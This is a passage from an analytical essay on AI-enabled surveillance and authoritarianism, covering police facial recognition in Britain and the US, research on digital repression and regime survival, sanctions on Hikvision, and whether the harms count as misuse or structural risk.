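No Act of Parliament specifically authorises live facial recognition, so police rely on their general powers, within human rights and data protection law. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because the rules left officers too much freedom to decide where to put cameras and whom to look for. Police forces then wrote more detailed policies. In 2026, the High Court rejected Thompson and Carlo's challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy and found that the policy complied with human rights law,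 according to the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

The technology has spread gradually. London's police tried it at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016, began regular use in 2020 and tested cameras on fixed street poles in Croydon in 2025. Between the start of 2024 and the 2026 judgment, they made more than 2,100 arrests with it. Zoë Garbett, a Green politician, objects in the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) that this rapid expansion has no clear legal authority. The High Court found the policy lawful, but her point that Parliament never decided how far the police should go is still reasonable.

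### Face scans by US immigration agents

In 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave its agents a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government databases that include photographs border officers take of travellers. 404 Media, a technology news site, revealed the app that June. According to a government document the site later published, people could not refuse a scan, and the authorities would keep the pictures for 15 years, even those of US citizens.

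Congress passed no new law for this. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, itself approved the app. Wired reported in February 2026 that the department approved it after dismantling its central privacy reviews and quietly removing limits on facial recognition.

By January 2026, agents had used the app more than 100,000 times, according to a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago. These figures show how widely ICE adopted the app but don't measure its accuracy. In Oregon, it gave two different wrong names for the same woman, 404 Media reported. Errors are especially serious because ICE gives a match so much weight. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told his staff that a match was a "definitive" finding about someone's status and that agents could disregard a birth certificate. London's officers, by contrast, are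 supposed to treat an alert as a reason to check.

Agents also began using facial recognition on people who were not suspected of breaking immigration law. In January 2026, The New York Times reported that agents in Minneapolis had used it on protesters and other citizens.

At the same time, ICE was combining more records. In April 2025, it agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help officials choose whom to deport and track who had left. That month, the government also arranged for the tax authority to share addresses with ICE. ICE asked for the addresses of 1.28 million people and received about 47,000 before a federal judge blocked the sharing in November, ruling that it broke taxpayer privacy law.

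Nicholas Wright had hoped established democracies would prevent this kind of merging. The executive went ahead with it, and a court stopped one part of the project after tens of thousands of records had been transferred.

### Gradual drift or deliberate decisions?

In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025), the US law professor Matthew Tokson argues that AI policing tends to push any government towards authoritarian rule. Like Feldstein, he expects automation to reduce the number of officers a ruler needs and to make protests harder to organise. He adds that a robot would carry out orders that might make a person hesitate. When South Korea's president sent soldiers into parliament in December 2024, an opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked him whether he was ashamed, and he backed down.

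None of this requires a leader who set out to become a dictator, because later mayors and presidents inherit a system bought to fight crime. The opposing view is that courts, legislatures and elections keep the technology within limits. The trade study gives this view some support, since it found that elections in mature democracies did not consistently get worse after those countries bought Chinese surveillance AI.

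The use of cameras or facial recognition widened in all five countries, but the decisions differ in how easily one can trace them.

| Country | Earlier purpose | Wider use | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Transport security in the metro | Finding peaceful protesters | Police, by 2019, with no published decision |
| Iran | Monitoring traffic and streets | Enforcing the headscarf rule | Police, in April 2023 |
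| Hungary | Criminal investigations | Any petty offence, including attending a banned march | Parliament, on 18 March 2025 |
| Britain | Short trials | Regular use by several police forces | Police forces and ministers, in many steps since 2016 |
| United States | Checking travellers at the border | Identifying people on the street | Department of Homeland Security, in 2025 |

Britain fits the idea of drift best, since no single decision explains the expansion. It also has the least evidence of political abuse among these cases. Hungary's law and the US app came from identifiable officials who wanted a particular result. In Russia, the lack of a published decision more likely reflects secrecy than no intent.

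Tokson could reply that deliberate decisions are easier when the system already exists, and the Hungarian case supports him. Hungary's police had used facial recognition since 2015, so parliament could extend its use to protesters in a single day. Orbán could have banned Pride without the software, but the threat to fine thousands of people the police didn't know would have been much less credible.

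The other parts of his argument have less support in these cases. Officers made the arrests in Moscow, London and Minneapolis, so leaders still needed their loyalty. His concern about lost discretion fits the American app better, if agents do trust a match over a birth certificate. His evidence that AI reduces protest comes largely from China, where the size of the effect is uncertain.

Tokson also warns of selective enforcement. If cameras can catch almost everyone breaking some minor rule, the police can choose whom to punish. Glukhin's offence was failing to give notice of a cardboard figure, and the Hungarian marchers risked a fine for a petty offence. In both cases, the government had made a peaceful act illegal, and the technology then helped the police find the people who did it.

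Institutions did constrain surveillance in Hungary, and partly in the United States, but they acted slowly. Nearly four years passed between Glukhin's arrest and his winning the case in Strasbourg. Hungarian protesters lived under the 2025 law for about a year before the court ruling and the election. Elections also protect some people better than others. Hungarians who objected to the ban on Pride could vote against Orbán, but most of the immigrants ICE looks for cannot vote.

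Tokson wants judges and lawmakers to act before such systems spread. He would let police search recorded video after someone reports a crime, but only for people or places clearly linked to it, and perhaps only for serious crimes. He would also let local civilian boards approve or reject AI systems. Limiting searches to serious crimes would have ruled out those for Glukhin and for people at a banned march, including searches of old recordings that the AI Act's ban does not cover. But the limit would have done little to protect them unless a court enforced it and the police had to obey.

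## Has surveillance AI kept autocracies in power longer?

Cameras helped the Russian and Iranian governments punish people, but no one has shown that either government needed cameras to stay in office. Some writers treat as settled the strongest of the early predictions, that surveillance AI would keep autocracies in power longer, though nobody has yet demonstrated it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Surveillance Technology & the Global Decline in Democracy*, for example, describes modern authoritarian rulers as "virtually inoculated" against internal revolt.

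The main cross-country study of the question mostly covers internet controls and ends in 2017. Several governments have faced uprisings or rebellions since then, but those cases are hard to interpret.

### Digital repression and regime collapse

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, tested whether dictatorships that use more digital repression are less likely to collapse. They relied on country experts who had rated governments for Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. They combined six of the ratings into one index:

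- censorship of social media posts
- monitoring of political content on social media
- shutdowns of social media
- shutdowns of the internet
- blocking of websites
- use of social media platforms that the state controls

Only one of the six items, monitoring, concerns surveillance, and a government can do that monitoring with or without AI. None covers cameras, facial recognition or police databases. The period, 2001 to 2017, is also too early. When it ended, Moscow was only starting to use live facial recognition and the IJOP in Xinjiang was new.

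Forty-one regimes collapsed in those years, a risk of about 3.7% per regime per year. When Frantz and colleagues compared different regimes, a score one unit higher (slightly more than a standard deviation) was associated with a risk about 1.3 percentage points lower in the following year. If that effect were real, it would raise a regime's chance of lasting ten years from about 69% to 78%. But the result was not statistically significant under two other common models, and Frantz and colleagues advise caution about it.

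They also compared each regime with itself over time, which is a better test because it removes lasting differences between regimes, such as a loyal army or oil income. The effect was close to zero, so regimes that repress more online may last longer for other reasons. The test is not very sensitive, though, because less than a fifth of the variation in the index comes from changes within regimes.

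The same study found clearer effects on protest. A one-unit increase in digital repression lowered the chance of any anti-government protest in a given year by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58%. In the same set of countries, this decline in protest did not measurably prolong regimes' survival. Increases in digital repression also went with more torture and political killing, which suggests that dictators use digital tools alongside violence rather than in place of it.

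The index correlates only weakly (0.17 to 0.25) with outside records of internet shutdowns and website blocking. Frantz and colleagues think this is partly because some of those records count local shutdowns, such as those in Kashmir, while V-Dem's experts rate the country as a whole.

The index also combines tools that can work against each other. A government that cuts off the internet can no longer read what people write there. The political scientist Anita Gohdes studied this trade-off in Syria and Iran. According to a summary by the Social Science Research Council, she argues that online surveillance lets security forces choose their targets more selectively, while shutdowns accompany larger and more indiscriminate violence. Fulcrum's *When Digital Repression Backfires* describes how the Myanmar army's shutdowns after its 2021 coup pushed opponents towards encrypted apps and satellite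 internet. If shutdowns backfire and monitoring works, a combined index could hide both effects.

### Newer studies measure other things

*When Algorithms Replace Parties* (Martínez Pérez, 2026), a conference paper, is the study that best separates AI surveillance from censorship and shutdowns. It followed 65 authoritarian regimes from 2000 to 2023, using an index of AI surveillance adoption and comparing each regime with itself over time. After adoption, ruling parties were more united around the leader and had stronger local branches. Power became more personal, the ruling coalition shrank, and opposition parties held fewer seats in parliament.

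Martínez Pérez's explanation is that elites who know they are being watched stop talking to each other, so they cannot bargain with the ruler or plot together. But the paper measures how power is shared and does not test whether these regimes lasted longer. They might not have, because earlier research found that dictatorships built around one person tend to be shorter-lived than those run by an established party. A leader who uses surveillance to weaken the party could be safer in the short term but leave behind a regime that cannot manage a succession.

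Causation could also run the other way, since a leader who is already concentrating power has more reason to buy the technology.

Other recent studies address the question less directly. Yoo and Moon (2025), in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, examined how rulers in 81 authoritarian countries used online disinformation against rivals in the elite, but their data end in 2014. *Modelling temporal dynamics* (2023), which covers 151 countries, found that the spread of internet use increased protests in non-democracies between 1990 and 2010 but not afterwards. That fits the idea that governments learned to control the internet, although mobile phone subscriptions continued to have a small positive effect on protests. The study tested censorship as the explanation, and it measured protests rather than how long regimes survived.

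### Democracy was declining before facial recognition spread

V-Dem scores countries from 0 to 1 on liberal democracy, which combines fair elections with civil liberties and checks on the government. When the world's average began to fall depends on how much weight each country gets. The figures below come from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

| Weight given to each country | Peak year | Score at peak | Fall by 2025 |
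|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal | 2012 | 0.41 | 10% |
| By population | 2003 | 0.39 | 30% |
| By size of economy | 2000 | 0.60 | over 36% |

All three peaks came before surveillance AI was common. More than half of the international deals that Beraja and colleagues found date from 2018 or later. Dictatorships were also already lasting longer by then. Frantz and colleagues report that from 1946 to 2000, the typical dictatorship governed for about a decade, and that after 2000 the figure was almost 25 years.

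AI surveillance therefore cannot have started the decline, but it could have made the later part worse. In 2005, 12 countries were becoming more autocratic. The number overtook that of democratising countries in 2012, reached a record 50 in 2021 and stood at 44 in 2025. Much of this rise coincided with the spread of facial recognition, but also with the growth of social media and many other changes.

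The fall since 2021 is equally poor evidence that surveillance doesn't matter. Nord and colleagues point out that Russia and Türkiye left the list because they had become stable autocracies, and expect that later data may raise the 2025 figure.

A rise in the number of autocracies also doesn't show that autocrats are staying in power longer, because the number can rise when more democracies fail. Closed autocracies, which hold no multiparty elections for the top office, increased from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025. Several of the new ones, including Mali, Burkina Faso and Myanmar, had military coups in those years, and a coup doesn't require facial recognition.

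Carrozza and colleagues expect AI to matter most in countries that are still becoming autocratic. China spent decades building its network of local officials and informers, while a new autocrat can now buy parts of such a system ready-made. If they are right, studies of old dictatorships will miss most of the effect. Their argument is plausible, but the closest evidence is that countries importing Chinese surveillance AI have worse elections, and those governments may have intended to undermine elections anyway.

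### Bangladesh and Syria in 2024

Sheikh Hasina had governed Bangladesh for 15 years when students began protesting against job quotas in the summer of 2024. Her government shut down the internet, and security forces killed hundreds of people. The protests grew into a movement to remove her. The army declined to shoot at crowds that defied a curfew, and she fled to India on 5 August.

Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria fell in December 2024, when rebels took the main cities in less than two weeks. They had built up their forces in a part of the country that his police did not control, and many of his soldiers gave up with little resistance.

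The governments of Bangladesh and Syria both used digital repression heavily. They were in the top quarter of about 90 regimes in a ranking by Frantz and colleagues, which averages scores up to 2017. Tunisia, whose ruler fell to protests in 2011, ranked third. These cases count against the claim that digital control makes a ruler immune to revolt.

The collapse of these two governments is much weaker evidence about AI. Bangladesh's security services were known for intercepting phone calls and internet traffic, and Syria's for monitoring communications during the civil war. Gohdes's data on violence in Syria cover 2011 to 2015, according to the CPH Tech Policy Brief, so they don't show what technology Assad's police had when he fell. There is little public evidence that either government used facial recognition on a scale close to Moscow's. Their collapse cannot show that AI surveillance fails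 if they barely had it. Syria is a poor test in any case, because cameras that identify protesters are little use against an advancing army.

Hasina's fall also did not immediately produce a democracy. V-Dem downgraded Bangladesh to a closed autocracy in 2025, when an unelected interim government was in charge. A study that counts the end of a regime as a success for democracy would misclassify this case.

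### Iran in January 2026

Iran is a better test because its police were already using cameras and some facial recognition to enforce the dress code. Millions of people nevertheless protested across all 31 provinces in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian call these the largest protests since 1979.

They attribute the regime's survival to extreme violence, which involved live ammunition and foreign Shia militias and may have killed more than 30,000 people. Ilves (2026), in *بعد ستة أشهر* ("Six months later"), describes security forces killing thousands of protesters within two days. The number of deaths is uncertain, but in both accounts the government relied on armed men willing to shoot, a dependence from which Feldstein had expected AI to free rulers.

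Surveillance may have been more useful after the January protests. By September, the police had arrested 6,000 people over them, according to Anadolu Agency's *Iran police chief says 6,000 people arrested so far over January protests* (2026). Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) shows that the search was continuing in October. By November, at least 121 of those arrested had been sentenced to death, according to a rights group cited in Rad's *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount* (2026). Footage could have helped the police find some of these people, but the totals do not show how many they found that way. If surveillance helped remove organisers who would have led the next uprising, it may have benefited the regime in a way that was not visible in January.

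A war then made Iran's case harder to interpret. Israeli and American airstrikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February, but the Islamic Republic survived him. Whatever happens to the regime now, the war will be at least as likely an explanation as the surveillance cameras.

Iran had AI cameras and its government survived, while Bangladesh and Syria had few or none and their governments fell. This pattern fits the early prediction, but three cases are far too few to separate the effect of surveillance from that of the soldiers' behaviour, which explains the outcomes more directly. Iran's forces kept shooting, Bangladesh's army stopped and Syria's collapsed.

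The choice of cases also biases the evidence. Bangladesh, Syria and Iran attract attention because they had major revolts. If surveillance prevented a revolt in another country, that country is missing from these cases.

### Why a simple comparison may never work

Autocracies seldom collapse, and facial recognition has been in wide use for less than ten years, so even a large effect on their survival would be hard to detect. Suppose that half of the world's 92 autocracies used AI surveillance and half did not, that the two groups were otherwise alike, and that the usual risk of collapse was 3.7% a year. If the technology halved that risk, researchers would need about 27 years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it cut the risk by a quarter, they would need about 125 years.

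The governments best able to run a national surveillance system tend to be rich and well organised, which helps a regime survive anyway. China's Communist Party had ruled for more than six decades before modern facial recognition existed. Comparing China with a poor military government without such a system would therefore make the technology look more powerful than it is. If governments buy the technology during unrest, the comparison could instead make it look less powerful than it is.

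Protests that never happen leave no record, so a quiet city might have contented residents, frightened ones, or organisers whom the police detained before anyone gathered. East Germany shows how misleading the absence of protest can be. Frantz and colleagues cite an estimate that it had one spy for every 66 citizens, yet the regime collapsed within months in 1989, once it was unwilling to shoot protesters and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. The regime had lasted 40 years by then, and it is impossible to say how many of those years it owed to the spies.

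### Records that would help

Researchers would first need to know which tools each autocracy has and when it began using them. They would need to record when the police in each city switched a system on, not when the contract was signed, and to record facial recognition, message monitoring and internet shutdowns separately.

They would also need cases in which a government got the technology, or failed to get it, for reasons unrelated to how threatened it felt. A factory fire or a cancelled loan might delay one country's cameras by three years while a similar country received them on time. Comparing those two countries would be more informative than comparing countries as different as China and Chad.

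Because collapses are so rare, it would help to study more frequent events that can lead to them, such as coup attempts, defections by senior officials and small protests. Martínez Pérez's work on ruling coalitions is a start. If surveillance AI protects rulers, then after a system goes live, coup plots should fail earlier and fewer small protests should spread. Researchers would still have to check that the ruler had not bought the army's loyalty in the same year.

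The best evidence may come from governments that have already fallen. Historians learned how East Germany's secret police worked by reading its files. If the new governments in Damascus and Dhaka preserve the old police archives and let outsiders read them, researchers could learn which plots the authorities discovered, whether a machine or an informer exposed them, and which warnings nobody acted on. They would also learn about some of the protests that were planned but never took place.

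## What happened when governments penalised the suppliers?

Sanctions are a rough but practical form of the replacement test because a government removes one supplier and others can see whether the surveillance stops. Since 2019, the United States has limited what China's biggest camera makers can buy and sell. Hikvision, the best known, lost much of its American business and ended contracts with five local governments in Xinjiang, but police surveillance in China continued.

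Surveillance that continued after the penalties supports a structural explanation if it continued because other suppliers filled the gap, but not if the penalties were too narrow, late or poorly enforced to create one. Both happened, but weak penalties explain more of the continued surveillance.

### Limits on buying and limits on selling

In October 2019, the US Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign bodies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) names 20 police bodies in Xinjiang and eight companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. US officials decided that the police bodies had taken part in mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims, and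 that the companies had enabled it. The officials needed only "reasonable cause to believe" this, not a conviction.

Anyone supplying a listed organisation with a product covered by US export rules needs a licence, which the department normally refuses. The requirement also applies to resale within China and to deals in which the listed organisation is only a middleman. The department reviews applications case by case for a few products, such as some equipment that protects against chemical weapons.

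The listing does not stop Hikvision from selling cameras to the Xinjiang police or to anyone else. Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, said it would ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations", according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*. This aim is narrower than ending the repression. Hikvision's European branch replied that the company had been caught up in a broader political and trade dispute.

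Other measures limit what the companies can sell. Governments mostly adopted these to protect their own security, not to protect Uyghurs.

| Measure | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US Entity List, 2019 and 2023 | Purchases of US-controlled products by named companies and Xinjiang police | Police elsewhere in China, and products outside US export rules |
| US federal purchasing ban, passed in 2018 | Sales to federal agencies | Most private buyers |
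| US equipment rules, from 2022 | Sales of new camera models | Older models until July 2026, and for some uses since |
| British government instruction, 2022 | New Chinese-made cameras at sensitive government sites | Police stations and many other public buildings |
| Canadian order, June 2025 | All operations of Hikvision's Canadian subsidiary | Hikvision's business elsewhere |

In March 2021, the European Union and Britain also froze the assets of one police body and four Xinjiang officials, including the former security chief Zhu Hailun. These sanctions did not cover the camera makers. An EU regulation from the same year lets governments require a licence for "cyber-surveillance" exports that might be used for repression, but it defines such products as tools specially designed for covert monitoring, a definition that fits ordinary street cameras poorly. Because Europe barely penalised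 suppliers, the continued surveillance in Xinjiang is not evidence that European sanctions on them fail.

### Hikvision stayed in Xinjiang for five more years

IPVM's *Hikvision Hides Xinjiang R&D Activities* reports that Hikvision was still working on large surveillance projects in Xinjiang after the 2019 listing, and that it also had a research centre there. It had run an AI training programme at a paramilitary base in the region and barred Uyghurs from applying. When IPVM published this, Hikvision deleted the online posts IPVM had used as evidence. The projects did not breach the listing, which restricted what Hikvision could buy but not whom it could sell to.

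The limits on purchases had gaps too. Almost four years after the listing, The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (August 2023) reported that the company was still offering cameras with chips from the American company Nvidia. Hikvision may have bought the chips before the listing or obtained them later through middlemen. Either way, it had not yet needed to replace them completely.

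The Commerce Department added five of Hikvision's Xinjiang subsidiaries to its trade blacklist in March 2023. Wang's *US adds Hikvision subsidiaries from Xinjiang to its trade blacklist* reports that the department also confirmed that companies could be listed to protect human rights worldwide. Under the rules at the time, listing a parent company did not automatically cover its legally separate subsidiaries, so the companies that held the Xinjiang contracts had escaped the restrictions for more than three years.

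In December 2024, Hikvision told the Shenzhen stock exchange that it had ended its contracts with five local governments in Xinjiang (Reuters, 2024). One of Hikvision's subsidiaries is named after Moyu, the Chinese name for Karakax, the county in the leaked list of detainees. The contracts dated from 2017 and had reached a long maintenance phase, according to Biometric Update's *Hikvision cancels 5 biometric surveillance contracts in Xinjiang*. The article cites a Financial Times estimate that they were worth at most a few hundred million US dollars. Dahua has also ended contracts it agreed in 2016 and 2017 for five projects in Xinjiang.

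American pressure probably contributed to Hikvision's exit, since the exit involved exactly the five subsidiaries that the US government had listed. Biometric Update suggests that the company wanted to avoid further penalties under Donald Trump, who was about to return to office. But many Chinese local governments were also short of money, which would have made the contracts less attractive.

Hikvision left too late for its exit to show whether the police could have managed without it. They had its cameras throughout the years of mass detention, and giving up a maintenance contract does not switch the cameras off. For both rounds of listing, the evidence favours the view that the penalty was weak over the view that other suppliers replaced the listed companies.

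Even a strict penalty could not easily have separated Hikvision from the Chinese government, because the government both buys from the company and controls it. Hikvision's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) names CETC, the state-owned group whose subsidiary supplied the IJOP in Xinjiang, as its ultimate controller. State-owned companies together held over 40% of Hikvision's shares, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Surveillance Tech Series*. If Hikvision stopped serving the police, Beijing could give the work to another company it controls. That would be weaker support for a structural explanation than a competitor stepping in to make money, because the replacement would be acting on one government's orders.

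### How American companies helped build the police systems

The most detailed evidence on substitution comes from an Associated Press investigation, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025). It reported that American companies had to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance apparatus over 25 years. It drew on procurement records, classified Chinese blueprints, more than 100 interviews, and tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company. The reporters checked phone numbers and other details in the leak against public information, according to The Independent.

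According to Kang, IBM worked with Huadi, a state-owned defence contractor, in 2009 on the second phase of the Golden Shield, the police data system whose effects Xu studied. One blueprint contained the phrase "Consolidate Communist Party rule". Two years later, IBM bought i2, a program that helps police analyse data about suspects, and licensed Landasoft to sell it to police in China.

IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014. By April 2015, Landasoft was promoting its own similar program at an exhibition in Xinjiang, and it signed contracts with the Xinjiang police that autumn. One of its project managers wrote in an email, "The platform is developed based on i2." Kang reports that Landasoft's software powered the IJOP. Human Rights Watch had identified CETC's subsidiary as the supplier, but both accounts could be right if the subsidiary was the main contractor and used Landasoft's software.

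This is the clearest case of a replacement. Within about a year of IBM, an American supplier, leaving, the police could choose a Chinese copy of i2. By IBM's account, though, the company left by its own decision, not because of sanctions. The copy was also possible only because Landasoft had spent years selling the original. If IBM had never licensed i2 in China, a Chinese version might have taken much longer.

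Other parts of the system were harder to replace. Engineers told Kang that officials in Xinjiang preferred Chinese hardware but needed foreign software, including databases from Oracle and Microsoft, because it performed better and worked with the American systems they already had. Sales of American technology slowed considerably from 2019, and Chinese products replaced some of it. Yet in 2025, chips from Nvidia and Intel were still critical to Chinese police systems, and the police still had many contracts to maintain older American products, often through third parties.

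Much of this trade fell outside the 2019 listing, which named no police force beyond Xinjiang. In Jiangsu, on the east coast, police use a system with American servers, chips and databases to track the Yangs, a farming family who say officials seized their land illegally. The family has tried about 20 times in recent years to take its complaint to Beijing, and men have often stopped them before they left. According to criminal charges against the family, stopping their petitions cost about 37,000 US dollars, so acting on what surveillance finds is still expensive.

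Older US laws had gaps as well. After the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, the United States banned exports of policing equipment to China, but the ban does not account for newer technology or general-purpose products that police can also use. Four lawyers told the Associated Press that some of the sales might have violated at least the spirit of US export law. Raj Bhala, a trade law professor, stressed that violations were only "possible" and that a judgement would need more facts.

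### What the companies said

The companies deny breaking the law. IBM called any past dealings with Chinese agencies "old, stale interactions" and said any abuse of its older systems today was outside its control. It has no record of selling i2 to the Xinjiang police, says it has banned sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and suspended business with Huadi in 2019. Microsoft found no evidence that it had knowingly sold technology to the military or police for updates to the Golden Shield. Nvidia said it does not make surveillance systems or work with police in China. Dell, Cisco, Intel and Amazon's cloud business said they follow export controls. Landasoft did not reply.

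IBM blames the customer when it uses the word "misuse". This is reasonable when a dealer resells a general-purpose server to an unknown buyer, but less convincing when a company advertised to the police in the Communist Party's own vocabulary. Kang found sales material from IBM, Dell, Cisco and Seagate that used phrases such as "stability maintenance" and "key persons", the official terms for suppressing unrest and for people on police blacklists.

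### Would an earlier refusal have worked?

Valentin Weber, who studied Chinese police use of American technology, told the Associated Press that China's own capability had been "close to zero". If so, a refusal to sell in the early 2000s might have mattered far more than one in 2019. The problem among the sellers was structural, because IBM, Cisco and Oracle were all winning orders for the Golden Shield and any of them could have taken on more, so a single company's refusal would probably have achieved little. A US law that covered all of them would have been much harder for Beijing to get around, although German, Japanese and South Korean companies were also selling to China.

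The US government still has not cut off the supply of chips. In 2025, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Twenty former officials and security experts objected that the chips would reach China's military and intelligence services no matter who bought them. Nvidia replied that it had not designed the H20 for police surveillance.

China has alternatives to American chips for some purposes. *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (Smalley, 2026) reports that HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, sells camera chips with built-in face detection. But a chip that detects faces inside one camera can't replace the processors that search millions of records. As long as the police can still get American processors, nobody can tell how well they would manage with Chinese ones. For chips, then, continued surveillance is mainly evidence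 that American processors still reach the police despite the penalty.

### Banned in America, growing elsewhere

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves electronic equipment for sale in the United States, stopped approving new Hikvision and Dahua cameras in November 2022. Dealers could still sell models it had already approved. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the FCC that these were often "functionally identical" to the banned ones.

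The FCC notice *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026), issued by two of the agency's offices, closed part of this gap. From July 2026, companies could no longer import or market the older cameras for public safety, government buildings or other national security uses. The notice suspended the ban for critical infrastructure because a court had rejected the FCC's definition of that term. Other uses remain legal, and owners can keep the cameras they have.

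Some small dealers told the FCC that the ban would hurt them. One earned all its revenue from Hikvision products, and another had $500,000 worth of stock. But CTIA, a wireless trade association, said experience had shown that alternatives were available. In August 2026, two American distributors agreed to stop selling Hikvision and Dahua products in Nebraska, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Hilgers secures commitment from Resideo and ADI to cease all* (2026). In December, Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2026) reported that Hikvision had confirmed it would stop supplying cameras to the American market, though it may not leave the US security industry entirely.

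American buyers can therefore replace Hikvision fairly easily. But this mostly concerns ordinary security cameras in a democracy, so it is weak evidence about whether a police force could replace a system for tracking dissidents.

Hikvision could also replace its American customers. The table shows its results in billions of yuan.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total revenue | 89.3 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
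| Net profit | 14.1 | 12.0 | 14.2 |
| Main business outside China | 24.0 | 26.0 | 27.2 |
| Chinese public-sector customers | 15.4 | 13.5 | 12.9 |

The company's revenue has grown by roughly 60% since the first listing, from about 58 billion yuan in 2019. Hikvision (2026) reports that revenue was flat in 2025 but almost 12% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The foreign business is still expanding, with "sustained, robust growth" in emerging markets. The company might have grown faster without the penalties.

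Hikvision's sales to China's public sector, which includes the police, fell by 16% in two years. Sanctions are an unlikely cause, because none stops Chinese agencies from buying Hikvision cameras. Sales to small and medium-sized Chinese businesses fell by 26% in 2025, according to a stockbroker's note on the company's results. A weak economy and changes in how Hikvision sells its products would explain both declines better. Biometric Update's *Dahua distances itself from Xinjiang biometric surveillance by cancelling contracts* points out that domestic surveillance contracts were not enough to sustain SenseTime either.

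The American, British and Canadian limits on sales apply only in those countries. They keep Hikvision's cameras out of some buildings in London and Washington, but governments elsewhere can still buy them to watch their opponents. Britain's instruction did not cover its police stations, and Hikvision said in 2023 that it would stay in Britain. None of these measures was meant to stop Hikvision from supplying repressive governments, so the company's growth in emerging markets does not show that such an attempt would fail.

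## Do these outcomes count as structural risk, misuse or both?

The penalties on Hikvision were too weak to show whether other companies would have taken its place, so we can't use them to judge how much the harm depended on one supplier. The wider evidence supports different labels for different cases. Xinjiang was mainly misuse, because senior officials ordered the detentions and different leaders could have decided otherwise. The export trade comes closest to structural risk, because companies in dozens of countries compete for the same customers and most of them want sales rather than repression. Police purchasing in China and the spread of facial recognition in democracies involve both.

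### The argument for misuse

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, treats AI surveillance as misuse in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he discusses it under the heading "Misuse for seizing power" with autonomous weapons, propaganda and AI advice on strategy. He thinks a sufficiently powerful AI could break into most computer systems, read the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with a government, even those who have never said so. Autocrats today are limited by their need for people to carry out their orders, because people sometimes refuse, and Amodei expects AI to remove that limit.

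Amodei then ranks the groups that worry him most: China's Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Naming potential abusers fits an argument about misuse, but he chose these groups for their access to AI, their political power or their history of repression, and only the last of these says much about what they intend. He also writes that the tools "structurally tend to favor autocracies", and that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be "the default outcome" in China. A default outcome would not depend on an unusually cruel leader, which is close to the structural reading.

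Amodei's position also suits his company. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stirring up fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnerships with Palantir, which supplies software to US immigration agents. A company that sells to the American military has a commercial reason to rank a rival autocracy first among the dangers. That is a reason to check Amodei's argument but not to reject it, and he also includes democracies and his own industry among the dangers.

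The evidence from Xinjiang and Hungary supports the misuse reading better than his forecasts do. Chen Quanguo told the police they were being too soft. Viktor Orbán warned the organisers of Budapest Pride before his majority passed the law. In both cases a named politician wanted a particular group to suffer a particular consequence.

### The argument for structural risk

Dafoe described robust totalitarianism as an externality. Kilian goes further and argues that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. He says trust, power and incentives shape how severe accidents and misuse become. All three appear in Chinese policing, where the central leadership does not trust local officials' reports, wants more control over the agencies below it, and punishes mayors for protests.

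*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) offers a more specific reason why AI might make every government more repressive, which is that governments might need their citizens less. States treat their citizens tolerably well partly because they need workers to pay taxes, officials to run the administration, and soldiers and police to follow orders. Governments in South Korea and Taiwan, for example, invested in education to help their economies grow, and two generations later both countries were democracies. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security forces, which limits how badly it can treat the families of its own police.

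If AI does most of the work, this dependence weakens. The government can tax the owners of AI systems instead of ordinary workers, and it can replace some police with software and machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares such a state to "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income and so have less reason to listen to taxpayers. Nobody has to plan this outcome. Governments would adopt AI to keep up with rival states, to save money on administration and to have officials who do not take bribes or build their own power bases. Each step could look sensible to a well-meaning minister, but together they would make it easier for governments to ignore the public.

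This is a forecast about much more automated states, and the cases so far do not show it happening. Xinjiang hired tens of thousands of police while it was installing its data system, and Iran's government survived January 2026 because armed men were willing to shoot. Norway is also an exception to the comparison with oil. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, which suggests that existing institutions can withstand a change in the source of a government's revenue. *Gradual Disempowerment* itself says that AI surveillance is particularly attractive to states that put stability and control above other values. Surveillance may become cheaper for every government, but how each one uses it still depends on its aims.

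### Malice, incompetence and incentives

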